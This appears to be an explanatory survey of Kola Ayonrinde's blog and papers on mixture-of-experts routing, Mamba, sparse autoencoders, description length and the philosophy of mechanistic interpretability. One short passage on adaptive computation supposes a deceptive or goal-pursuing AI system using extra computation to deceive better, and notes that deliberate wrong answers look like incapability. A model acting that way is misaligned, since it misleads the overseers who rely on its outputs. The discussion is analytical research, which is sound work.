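# Kola Ayonrinde's blog and papers on sparse autoencoders and the philosophy of interpretability

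## The blog and its explanations of how language models are built

Kola Ayonrinde is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In the summer of 2024 he was a scholar in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme for AI safety research, mentored by Lee Sharkey and Jan Kulveit. He worked there on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few simpler parts. He published a workshop paper on the subject in 2024 and contributed to a benchmark in 2025. He then turned to the philosophy of the field, with papers such as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). He still builds tools, and in 2026 he and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published the J++ Lens, which reads the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning from its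 internal numbers. It succeeded on 55% of their test tasks, compared with 36% for the method it improves on.

Ayonrinde's blog goes back to 2023. In its early posts, he explains how engineers build and train large models, and his later papers assume this background.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list for each token. These lists are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. How a layer transforms its input depends on its parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards, and large models have billions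 of them.

Most language models follow a design called the Transformer. *Mamba Explained*, which the magazine The Gradient republished from Ayonrinde's blog post of 11 February 2024, divides a model's work into communication between tokens and computation within a token. In a Transformer, attention handles communication by comparing each token with all the earlier ones and mixing in information from those that matter. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) handles computation, working on one token's activation at a time. Mixture of experts changes the MLP, and Mamba replaces attention.

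### Mixture of experts

Ayonrinde's notes on mixture of experts are in *Awesome Adaptive Computation*, an annotated reading list that he started on GitHub on 17 August 2023 and kept extending into 2024. In this method, a layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Ayonrinde writes that the method is attractive because a model can gain capacity without needing more computation for every token.

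The router is a small table of learned weights, one row wᵢ per expert. For a token with activation x, it computes a score for each expert, sᵢ = wᵢ · x. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores and converts their scores into weights that add up to one, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over these k experts. Then it runs only these experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight, y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

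In a layer with eight experts and k = 2, expert 3 might score 2 for some token, expert 7 might score 1, and the others might score less. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 3 returns (2, 0) and expert 7 returns (0, 4), the layer's output is (1.46, 1.08). The layer doesn't run the other six experts for this token, though it may well run some of them for the next one. There are 28 possible pairs of experts. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* that nobody assigns the experts subjects and that any specialisation emerges in training.

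Mixtral 8x7B, whose weights Mistral AI released in December 2023 (*Mixtral of experts*, 2023), works this way, with eight experts in each layer and two active. Willison (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, quotes its makers as saying that each token has access to 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion. Let S be the number of parameters that every token uses, such as those for attention, and E the number in one expert, counted over all layers. Then, in billions, S + 8E = 47 and S + 2E = 13, so E is about 5.7 and S about 1.7. The name suggests a total of 56 billion because one expert plus the shared parameters comes to roughly 7 billion, but the model holds the shared parameters only once.

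The method reduces arithmetic, but the machine must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory. Several entries in the reading list therefore cover ways to fit such models on ordinary hardware, including one that compresses each parameter to less than one bit. The gap between total and active parameters has since widened considerably. Kimi K2, the example in the online explainer *Mixture of Experts*, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion per token, or three percent. Deng (2026) traces the growth from a handful of experts per layer to nearly 900.

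### Who picks whom

The scheme above is called token choice, because the layer takes each token and finds the best experts for it. To keep the hardware evenly busy, each expert has a fixed capacity, and a token whose preferred experts are full may get no expert at all in that layer. Engineers add penalty terms to the training objective to spread the load, and these need tuning. Texts from different users can also compete for the same experts, so the output for one text can depend on what else is in the batch. Ayonrinde's list includes a DeepMind paper that exploits this dependence in an attack. Token choice also uses the same k for every token, so a comma gets as much computation as the last digit of a hard sum.

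Expert choice reverses the selection, so that each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. With 16 tokens, eight experts and four places per expert, there are 32 places, still an average of two per token, but one token may now go to five experts and another to none. Every expert is always full, so the model needs no penalty terms. Ayonrinde calls this a "principled, truly compute-adaptive" model, wrote his own code for it, and later applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. However, the router learns whatever scores reduce the training error, and these may not match how difficult each token is.

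Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2024) dropped hard selection in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*. In their Soft MoE, each expert has one or more slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the tokens. If X is the table of token activations, with one row per token, and Φ holds a learned column of numbers for each slot, then XΦ gives a score for every pair of token and slot. Normalising each column of scores to sum to one gives a table D, and the slots are DᵀX. The experts process the slots, and a second table C, made by normalising each row of the same scores, mixes their outputs back into one activation per token. No token goes without an expert, no expert exceeds its capacity, and because every step is smooth, ordinary gradient training works on the whole layer.

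They tested this on images, where small patches of the picture serve as tokens. One of their mid-sized models matched a much larger standard Transformer while running 5.7 times faster, with 5.5 times as many parameters. They also tested versions with parts of the router removed. On a test with ten labelled pictures per class, the standard Transformer scored 62.3% and the full Soft MoE 74.8%. A version with no learned routing, which sent the first patch to the first expert, the second patch to the second and so on, scored 69.1%, so more than half of the gain came from having separate experts. The reading list includes a similar result for language, where a fixed rule that assigns tokens to experts does about as well as learned routers in some settings. Ayonrinde infers that the routers of the time were poorly optimised. It may also be that what a router learns matters less than its name implies,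 which would count against his remark that these models are useful for "compartmentalising knowledge".

Soft MoE did not suit language models, because they produce text one token at a time. In training, the activation for the fifth token can depend only on the first five tokens, or the model would have access to the token it is supposed to predict. Soft MoE's slots break this rule because they average over the whole text. Expert choice has a milder version of the same problem, since whether an expert processes the fifth token depends on how the sixth one scores.

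The slides of the Mixture of Experts Reading Group's *Soft MoE* session consider two ways to stop the method from using later tokens. The first gives every expert a separate slot for each position in the text, and each slot averages only the tokens up to that position. But Soft MoE works best with about as many experts as tokens and one slot per expert, so a text of 1,000 tokens would need a million slots instead of a thousand, which removes the saving. The second assigns each new position to one particular expert. The experts overfit to position if the assignment is fixed, treating "cat" as the fifth word differently from "cat" as the sixth, and fail to specialise if it is random. Puigcerver and colleagues gave much the same warning about tying tokens to slots and left the problem to future work. *SoftMoE* (2026), a different method despite its name, brings smooth routing to language models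 by letting training determine how many experts each layer uses.

### More computation for harder problems

The reading list covers adaptive computation, which includes any system that adjusts how much work it does for each input. Mixture of experts is one of several headings. In early exit, a model stops partway through its layers when the answer is already clear. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. Ayonrinde wrote "This is the real deal folks!" about Quiet-STaR, the entry that excited him most. In this 2024 Stanford method, the model writes hidden reasoning tokens before it continues the text.

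In a short section on safety, Ayonrinde divides failures by their cause. If a system fails because it uses too little computation, Ayonrinde argues, letting it use more on hard problems should reduce mistakes and make it more resistant to inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead it. But if the worry is deception, or a system that has come to pursue its own goals through internal search, extra computation at the time of use makes the system better at deceiving or pursuing those goals, which would not be mistakes from its point of view.

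The section offers no experiment for either half of the distinction, but the distinction is sound. It barely applies to ordinary token choice, because that uses the same amount of computation for every token, but it applies directly to hidden reasoning and search. A wrong answer looks the same from outside whether the model was incapable of a right one or intended to get it wrong, so telling the two apart would require some view of the computation itself.

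The blog also has a post on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for training large models across many processors. The reading list covers DeepSpeed-MoE, the branch of DeepSpeed for mixture-of-experts models. It includes a design that puts more experts in the higher layers and a method for distilling the resulting model into a smaller one.

### Mamba Explained

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in training. When the model generates text, it stores a record of every earlier token, so memory use and the time per new token grow with the length. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced shortly before the post, replaces attention with a state space model, a type of model from control theory. Gu and Dao reported that their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size.

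Ayonrinde introduces the idea of state with Temple Run, a 2011 phone game in which a runner dodges obstacles. A program that keeps track of the runner's position and speed and the nearest obstacle can work out most of the next picture, so it only needs to look at what appears at the top of the screen. The state is what the program keeps track of, which Ayonrinde describes as "a compression of the past". As the post defines it, the state and the new input together fully determine how the system will behave, so nothing else about the past is useful.

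Two equations express this. With h for the state, x for the input and y for the output,

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t) + D x(t)

The matrix A controls how the state changes on its own, and therefore how fast old information fades. B controls what the new input adds to the state, C controls how the state affects the output, and D controls what passes directly from input to output.

These equations treat time as continuous, whereas tokens arrive one by one. Discretisation converts between the two. Over a short step of length Δ, the rate of change h′ is roughly the difference between the new state and the old one divided by Δ. Putting that into the first equation gives

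hₜ₊₁ ≈ (I + ΔA) hₜ + ΔB xₜ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state as it was. Take a state of a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1. For Δ = 0.1 the new state is 0.9 of the old one plus 0.1 of the input. For Δ = 3 the formula yields −2 times the old state, which is nonsense, and this is one reason why Mamba uses a more exact version in which the share that remains is exp(ΔA). For Δ = 3 that share is 5%, and the new input supplies the other 95%. Hence the reading of Δ in *Mamba Explained* as a dwell time: a large Δ concentrates on the present token and a small one passes over it.

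The model described so far treats every token the same way. Mamba adds selectivity, which makes the matrices depend on the input. A filler word with Δ = 0.01 then leaves 99% of the old state in place, while a name with Δ = 3 overwrites nearly all of it. (Ayonrinde writes that all four matrices vary with the input, but in Gu and Dao's design A itself stays fixed after training, and the input acts on it through Δ.) Selectivity also rules out a faster way to compute the outputs. With fixed matrices, the third output is CBx₂ + CABx₁ + CA²Bx₀, and the multipliers CB, CAB and CA²B are the same for every text, so a computer can prepare them in advance and process the whole text at once. With selectivity they change from token to token, and Gu and Dao had to recover the speed by carefully programming the graphics chip.

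Readers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, objected that all this amounts to a moving average with learned forgetting. That is literally true of the one-number example and a fair description of the core of the full model, because A is diagonal and the entries of the state do not act on one another directly. Ayonrinde partly concedes the point when he tells readers who know recurrent networks, an older design that also carries a state from step to step, to trust their sense of familiarity. But the objection is about how new the design is, not how well it works. A model stacks many such averages, with forgetting rates that depend on the text, and whether that is enough to rival attention has to be measured.

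In the post, Ayonrinde sorts designs by how they manage their state. Older recurrent networks keep a small state and compress badly, while a Transformer keeps everything and works out what is relevant only when it needs it. Mamba keeps a small state and selects what goes into it. Ayonrinde builds on this to propose a library of ready-made states. Someone would run the model over twenty physics textbooks, save the state and share it, and other people could then ask questions without the model having to read the books again. He calls this "unlimited in-context learning". His own account of compression gives reason to doubt the word "unlimited", since a state of fixed size has to lose most of twenty textbooks, and a physics question is likely to need the details.

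He argues that most existing interpretability experiments carry over to Mamba, but that tracing how information moves between tokens becomes subtler. Attention can "teleport" information from one position to another and leaves a record of which token drew on which, whereas in Mamba everything travels through the state. He tested this on a standard sentence in which Shelby and Emma have fun at school and one of them gives an apple to the other, whom the model must name. He intervened on the state at different positions and found that information about the giver reaches the end of the sentence through the hidden state. The experiment covers only one kind of sentence and doesn't show how the state encodes the name.

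Ayonrinde's safety claim was that a language model with real long-term memory would bring back older worries about agents. Language models had seemed to him safer than earlier game-playing agents because their training gave them no long-term goals, and he thought few of those worries applied to a Transformer that could take in only 8,000 tokens. That limit was already becoming outdated when he wrote, as Mixtral had come out two months earlier with room for 32,000 tokens. Agents then arrived although Mamba had not displaced attention. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post on Tri Dao's website, names coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code as a main reason for soaring demand for computation.

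The same post shows how well the expectations of 2024 have held up. Mamba is much faster when the model has to both read and write long texts. In a test on one chip with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, a Transformer took 977 seconds to read 16,384 tokens and write as many, while the newest Mamba took 141. At 512 tokens the two were level, and for reading alone the Transformer was faster even at the longest length. *Mamba-3 Part 1* concedes that models with a fixed state "naturally underperform" Transformers on tasks that require finding a particular fact in a text, and predicts that in language models fixed-state layers will mostly work alongside attention. Ayonrinde had written that Mamba was not the end for Transformers and saw value in combining the two, a view that has held up better than the idea of a library of states.

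He closed with a bet between two researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, on whether attention would stay dominant. In early 2024 the bet had three years left, so it should be settled around the start of 2027. Attention has remained dominant so far, though a model with a few attention layers among many Mamba-like ones would be hard to score.

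## Sparse autoencoders as short descriptions of a network's activations

Anyone with a copy of a language model can print its activations, but people can't interpret the raw numbers directly. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, produces 768 of them per token at every layer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite the activations as a sum of parts that a person might understand. There are many ways to do this, and Ayonrinde's 2024 papers are about how to choose the best one.

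### Why a single neuron can be hard to read

A natural way to start interpreting a network is to study single neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP computes on the way to its output. A researcher collects the inputs that make a neuron's value large and looks for what they have in common. Often they have nothing obvious in common. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this polysemanticity and give one suspected cause, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction in the space of activations.

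Two neurons can hold three concepts this way. If French is the direction (1, 0), cooking is (−0.5, 0.87) and chess is (−0.5, −0.87), the three are at equal angles. The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, and a reading below zero means the concept is treated as absent. When only French is present, the readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, so French is correctly identified. When cooking and chess occur together, the activation is (−1, 0) and the reading for each is only 0.5. When all three occur, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation rises with French and falls with cooking and chess, so no single label fits it.

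### How an SAE works

An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder computes one value for each feature in a large dictionary and sets negative values to zero. Its decoder multiplies every feature's direction by its value and adds up the results. With x for the activation, zᵢ for the value of feature i and dᵢ for its direction,

z = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

where training sets W, b, c and the directions. The training objective is to minimise

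|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most values to zero, and λ controls its strength. Researchers actually want to limit the number of active features, L0, but that count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

The substitute penalty also shrinks feature values. If an activation is exactly twice a feature's unit-length direction, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, where z is the value the SAE gives that feature. The loss is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the SAE gives 1.8 instead of 2. A later design, TopK, avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values for each token.

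In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer Transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Ayonrinde's blog post on the method, "Dictionary Learning with Sparse AutoEncoders", is dated 3 November. In *Reading The Dictionary*, Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and two co-authors recommend the post as an in-depth description.

They followed Anthropic's design, using their own one-layer model, trained on text in several languages, and dictionaries of 512 to 16,384 features. One feature responded to Japanese legal terminology and another to Arabic inside English text. But they guessed that over half of the features with interpretable inputs had no interpretable effect on the output. As the dictionaries grew, the number of live features stayed roughly constant, and the rest were dead, meaning they practically never became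 active.

### The shortest message

Sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes description length instead. Suppose someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend, who will accept errors within some tolerance. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for every token, the values of the active features. The friend runs the decoder to rebuild the activations. Over enough tokens, the decoder's share of the transmitted bits becomes negligible, so the description length is in effect the number of bits per token. The paper takes the best SAE to be the one with the shortest description among those that stay within the tolerance. It calls this an MDL-SAE, for minimal description length, and presents the choice as a form of Occam's razor.

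If L0 features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each value takes B bits, the message needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂D)

bits, since the sender must name each active feature as well as give its value. Take a dictionary of 16,384 features, where a name takes 14 bits. With 8 bits per value and 50 active features, a token costs 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. A dictionary of 1,048,576 features might bring the number of active features down to 45, but a name now takes 20 bits and the token costs 45 × 28 = 1,260. The second SAE is sparser and its description is longer. It would have to manage with 39 active features to come out ahead.

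This fixed-length code simplifies the one in the paper, which gives common events short codes and rare events long ones. Under the paper's code, a feature that is active with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per token for its on-off state, plus the bits needed for its value when it is on. If all features are equally common, the two dictionaries above need about 890 and 1,078 bits, so the first still gives the shorter description.

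A compressed explanation isn't necessarily readable, because a powerful non-linear decoder could shorten the message by combining features in ways that are hard to separate. Ayonrinde and his co-authors therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together must be approximately the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. Without this condition, understanding the features could require studying how they interact, and a dictionary of 16,384 features contains 134 million pairs, too many for anyone to study.

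### Digits and GPT-2

They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities, all with the same reconstruction error (0.015) on images held back from training, then rounded the values to about 5 bits and computed the description lengths. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned dots and small fragments, while very wide ones with few active features learned features close to whole digits from the training set. The description was shortest in between, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

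The result is appealing because a person would also describe a digit by its strokes. However, the SAEs worked on the images themselves, not on a network's activations, and the researchers judged by eye which features were meaningful. The best width also depends on the tolerance someone chooses.

For language models, the paper gives a calculation but no experiment. A published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, with 65 active per token. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 bits to identify it, so a token needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each needs 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, and the paper calculates that it needs 13,993 bits.

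A reader of the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* could not reproduce the last figure. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one 128-token text takes 128 × log₂(50,257) = 1,999 bits. The reply in the comments explained that this number had been multiplied by the 7 bits of a value. The paper's own formula adds the 7 bits, which gives 2,006. The SAE's description is still shorter, but by a factor of 1.4 rather than ten.

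The comparison with the raw activations also overstates the SAE's advantage. The SAE reproduces only 93% of their variance, while the direct message is treated as exact, which the paper acknowledges is slightly unfair. By standard results in information theory, about two bits per number would be enough to send the activations with a 7% error, which would shorten the direct message from 5,376 bits to roughly 1,500 to 1,700. A better code would shorten the SAE's message too, but most of its fourfold advantage comes from allowing error only in the SAE's message.

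### Splitting and hierarchy

In a larger dictionary, several narrower features often replace a single one, which is called feature splitting. Some splitting is desirable, as when a feature for mathematical terms divides into features for quantifiers, category theory and so on. But Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. The compression paper attributes such cases to rewarding sparsity.

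Suppose that concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other, so that both occur on 1%. An SAE with one feature for each concept has an average L0 of 0.2. An SAE with three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, reconstructs the activations equally well with an L0 of 0.19, because it never activates two features at once. Optimising for sparsity therefore always favours the split. But the split increases the description length from 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits to 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954, so minimising description length favours keeping the two original features. If A and B instead occurred together on 8% of tokens, splitting would reduce the description length to 0.685 bits, and a separate feature for the combination would be worth having.

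Hierarchies are a second case. Suppose half of all tokens concern animals, and half of those concern birds. A conventional SAE learns "bird" and "other animal", each active a quarter of the time, which takes 2H(0.25) = 1.62 bits per token. A hierarchical dictionary first encodes whether the token concerns an animal and, only if it does, whether that animal is a bird. This takes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, although the average L0 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The hierarchical code is always shorter because the conventional one uses bits to allow for both features being active at once, which never happens. However, the encoder and decoder would need the tree built into them, and the paper doesn't train such an SAE. It also doesn't show that choosing by description length would have removed the many features for the letter P.

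### Two explanations of one activation

Later in October 2024, Ayonrinde argued in a forum post that standard SAEs have a deeper problem, which he called incoherence. For a given dictionary and activation, two different sets of feature values may have the same L0 and error.

A dictionary that contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly in more than one way. One is (1, 0) + (0, 1). Another is 5/7 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5/7 × (0.8, 0.6), since those two directions add up to (1.4, 1.4). Both use two features, and if the four features have different labels, the same activation has two different explanations.

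The post gives an example with three directions, f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. Then f₁ + f₂ and (1 + α)f₁ + f₃ are the same activation. For α = 3, the second version uses four units of f₁, so any small mistake in the label for f₁ counts four times as much. Ayonrinde also found an approximate case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. According to the automatic labels, one version of an activation was purely about symbols and the other was partly about expressing inability. But α was only 0.01, so f₂ and f₃ were almost the same direction. The difference between the two descriptions may therefore come more from unreliable labels than from the algebra.

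He again proposes using description length to choose between versions. If f₁ is usually near 1 when active and rarely near 4, then 4 takes more bits to send, so the first version is shorter. In the example with (1, 1), suppose the first two features are each active on one token in 100 and the other two on one in 10,000. Naming the first pair takes about 13 bits, and naming the second takes about 27. This settles most ties but not all, because two versions could be equally common.

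One objection is that a trained SAE has an encoder, which returns one answer for each activation. Ayonrinde replies that someone could train a different encoder for the same dictionary and get a different answer, so preferring the existing encoder is a convention. He compares this to being invited to a house whose number is "the integer greater than 5". The guests can all agree to go to number 6, but they should admit that they chose it by agreement. His reply is logically correct, but the objection has some force in practice, and Ayonrinde himself tells SAE users that probably nothing dramatic follows from his argument.

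Later evidence suggests that the dictionary is the less stable part. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, then matched their features. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% had a counterpart in the other SAE. Many of the rest were also readable, so a single SAE misses many readable features. Dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. This may be because the penalty breaks ties, as it does for (1, 1), where the values sum to 2 in one version and 1.43 in the other, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

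### Sharing features out among tokens

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, took up a more practical question. TopK gives every token the same number of features, however hard it is to reconstruct. He treats the matter as one of allocation, by analogy with the routing of tokens to experts. There is a batch of tokens, a dictionary of features and a fixed budget of matches between them, and the encoder's values serve as scores. Take two tokens, four features and a budget of four matches:

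| Token | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Comma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

TopK with k = 2 activates features 1 and 2 for both tokens, so features 3 and 4 go unused. Mutual Choice selects the four highest scores anywhere in the table, so three features activate for the name and one for the comma. Feature Choice activates each feature for the tokens that score highest on it. With one token per feature, features 1 to 3 activate for the name and feature 4 for the comma, so every feature is used.

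Some features are much more common than others. Ayonrinde found that feature frequencies in OpenAI's published SAEs closely follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. He therefore gave the feature at rank i a share of the budget proportional to 1/(i + β), with β about 6.8 for GPT-2, so the most common feature gets nearly 14 times as many tokens as the hundredth. Equal shares scored more than ten percentage points lower on a measure of how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. He also added a training term that makes "dying" features, those whose frequencies fall well below the Zipf curve, reconstruct the SAE's remaining error.

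Ayonrinde trained the SAEs on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, first with Mutual Choice and then, optionally, with Feature Choice. Both preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at the same sparsity. Feature Choice had no dead features even with 34 million features in the dictionary, while 64.7% of the features in an Anthropic SAE of that size were dead.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because Feature Choice makes every feature active in each batch by design, and an active feature isn't necessarily useful. The Anthropic SAE was also trained on activations from a much larger model, and at 6,000 features TopK had no dead features either. The better predictions at equal sparsity are stronger evidence, though they come from one layer of one small model. The digit experiment used BatchTopK, a close equivalent of Mutual Choice that other researchers developed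 independently.

All these rules assume that larger values matter more. Ayonrinde lists this as a limitation, since a small value may be crucial in some contexts. Choosing across a batch also means that which features explain a token can depend on the other tokens in the batch, a drawback familiar from expert choice.

### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped develop the study of single neurons at OpenAI. He now argues that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, and he attributes the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. He finds that 99–100% of the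 neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data.

Evidence from language models points the same way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In their samples from work at Anthropic, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as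 well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His estimate is compatible with the new findings, since people can interpret individual neurons without understanding the whole network.

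If the findings hold, they remove the ambiguities described above. The network computes one value for each neuron, so there is no other set of values to choose from and no dictionary that changes with the random seed. Some superposition remains, however. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and each adds a fixed direction, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the same 768 numbers that pass between layers. The neurons therefore form a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions.

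This dictionary may not give short descriptions, however. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse. Its sparsity figures come from one model, in which keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 available neurons in each layer raised the prediction error by 2.9%. At 8 bits for each neuron's value and 12 bits to identify it, describing a single layer takes 6,400 bits per token. That is several times the SAE figures above, although the models and tolerances differ too much for a fair comparison. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

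## What counts as a mechanistic explanation

The papers on sparse autoencoders treat an explanation as a short message from which someone can rebuild the activations. A zip file is also a short message, but it doesn't help anyone understand the document it compresses. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2025), Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi tried to define what else an explanation of a network needs.

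They begin by pointing out that it is odd to have to study a mathematical object like a neural network by experiment. Researchers can look up every parameter, repeat any run exactly and change any number halfway through, which meteorologists can't do with the weather. But knowing every multiplication doesn't tell researchers why a network handles new inputs the way it does, so they still need experiments.

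### The explanatory view

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. One traditional view instead treats the network as an oracle, whose predictions people can trust only because of its track record or what they know about its training. They reason that regularities in the world make short descriptions possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. Training data inherit these regularities, and a network that does well on data it has never seen must have captured some of them, at least roughly. Its computation therefore has a structure, and an ideal account of its behaviour would describe that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this ideal account the ur-explanation.

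An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations. Suppose someone asks a model how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and it answers "four". A pattern of activation in the middle layers represents "heart" if it passes three tests, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must carry information, so that a simple classifier can tell from it whether the text concerns the heart. The model must use the pattern, so that removing it makes the answer worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that copying it into a run about kidneys makes the model more likely to treat the kidney as a heart.

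The weak point is the step from good predictions to a structure worth extracting, since a network may also predict well by memorising or by combining many rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks do this, but point to small networks in which researchers have found real algorithms. They also borrow the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success would likewise be a miracle if its representations did not roughly match the world. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer and its representations pass the three tests, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

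The second use is more convincing than the first because it rests on detailed checks of the network's internals. Accurate predictions show that a network has captured something about its data, but two networks can predict equally well with different algorithms, and people may not be able to understand either algorithm.

### Four conditions

The paper defines a valid mechanistic explanation as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. It discusses the first three but doesn't define the fourth. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), gives a one-line definition of each. The accounts in this table are invented, and all concern the model that answers "four".

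| Condition | What it requires | An account that meets it | An account that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the probabilities that the network gives to the next token, not what the surrounding software does | "Four" is likely because the middle layers compute "heart" | The chatbot says "four" because it used a search tool |
| Ontic | It refers to real things inside the network | A certain direction in the activations stands for "heart" | The model chooses the least effortful answer, where "effort" is no quantity in the network |
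| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a chain of causes from input to output, without gaps | Attention combines "pumps" and "blood", an MLP adds "heart", and later layers turn "heart" into "four" | The model usually says "four" when a question mentions blood |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong | Replacing "heart" with "kidney" will make "four" less likely | The model draws on its grasp of anatomy |

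The causal condition excludes correlations, as well as explanations that appeal to a law ("a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do") or a purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood"). Saying that the rod expands because its atoms vibrate harder and move further apart does qualify, because it describes a mechanism.

The model-level condition is partly a matter of convention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a step-by-step account of a whole system is conceivable, and that the field settled on models for historical reasons. They also acknowledge the drawback, since "only systems behave". An agent that searches the web, runs code and passes work to other agents may do things that no account of a single network covers. As more people use such agents, the definition leaves out more of what they want explained.

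The ontic condition is the hardest to check. Neurons are part of the original network, but an SAE's features come from a second network that researchers train. Many of these features change with the SAE's random starting values, so it is hard to argue that any one SAE's dictionary simply lists what the original network contains. The no-miracles argument could support the claim that a feature is real if it predicts the effects of interventions well, but researchers would have to make that argument separately for each feature.

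An explanation can meet the conditions without being good. A record of every multiplication between the question and "four" refers only to real things and has no gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and agree that it is neither concise nor illuminating.

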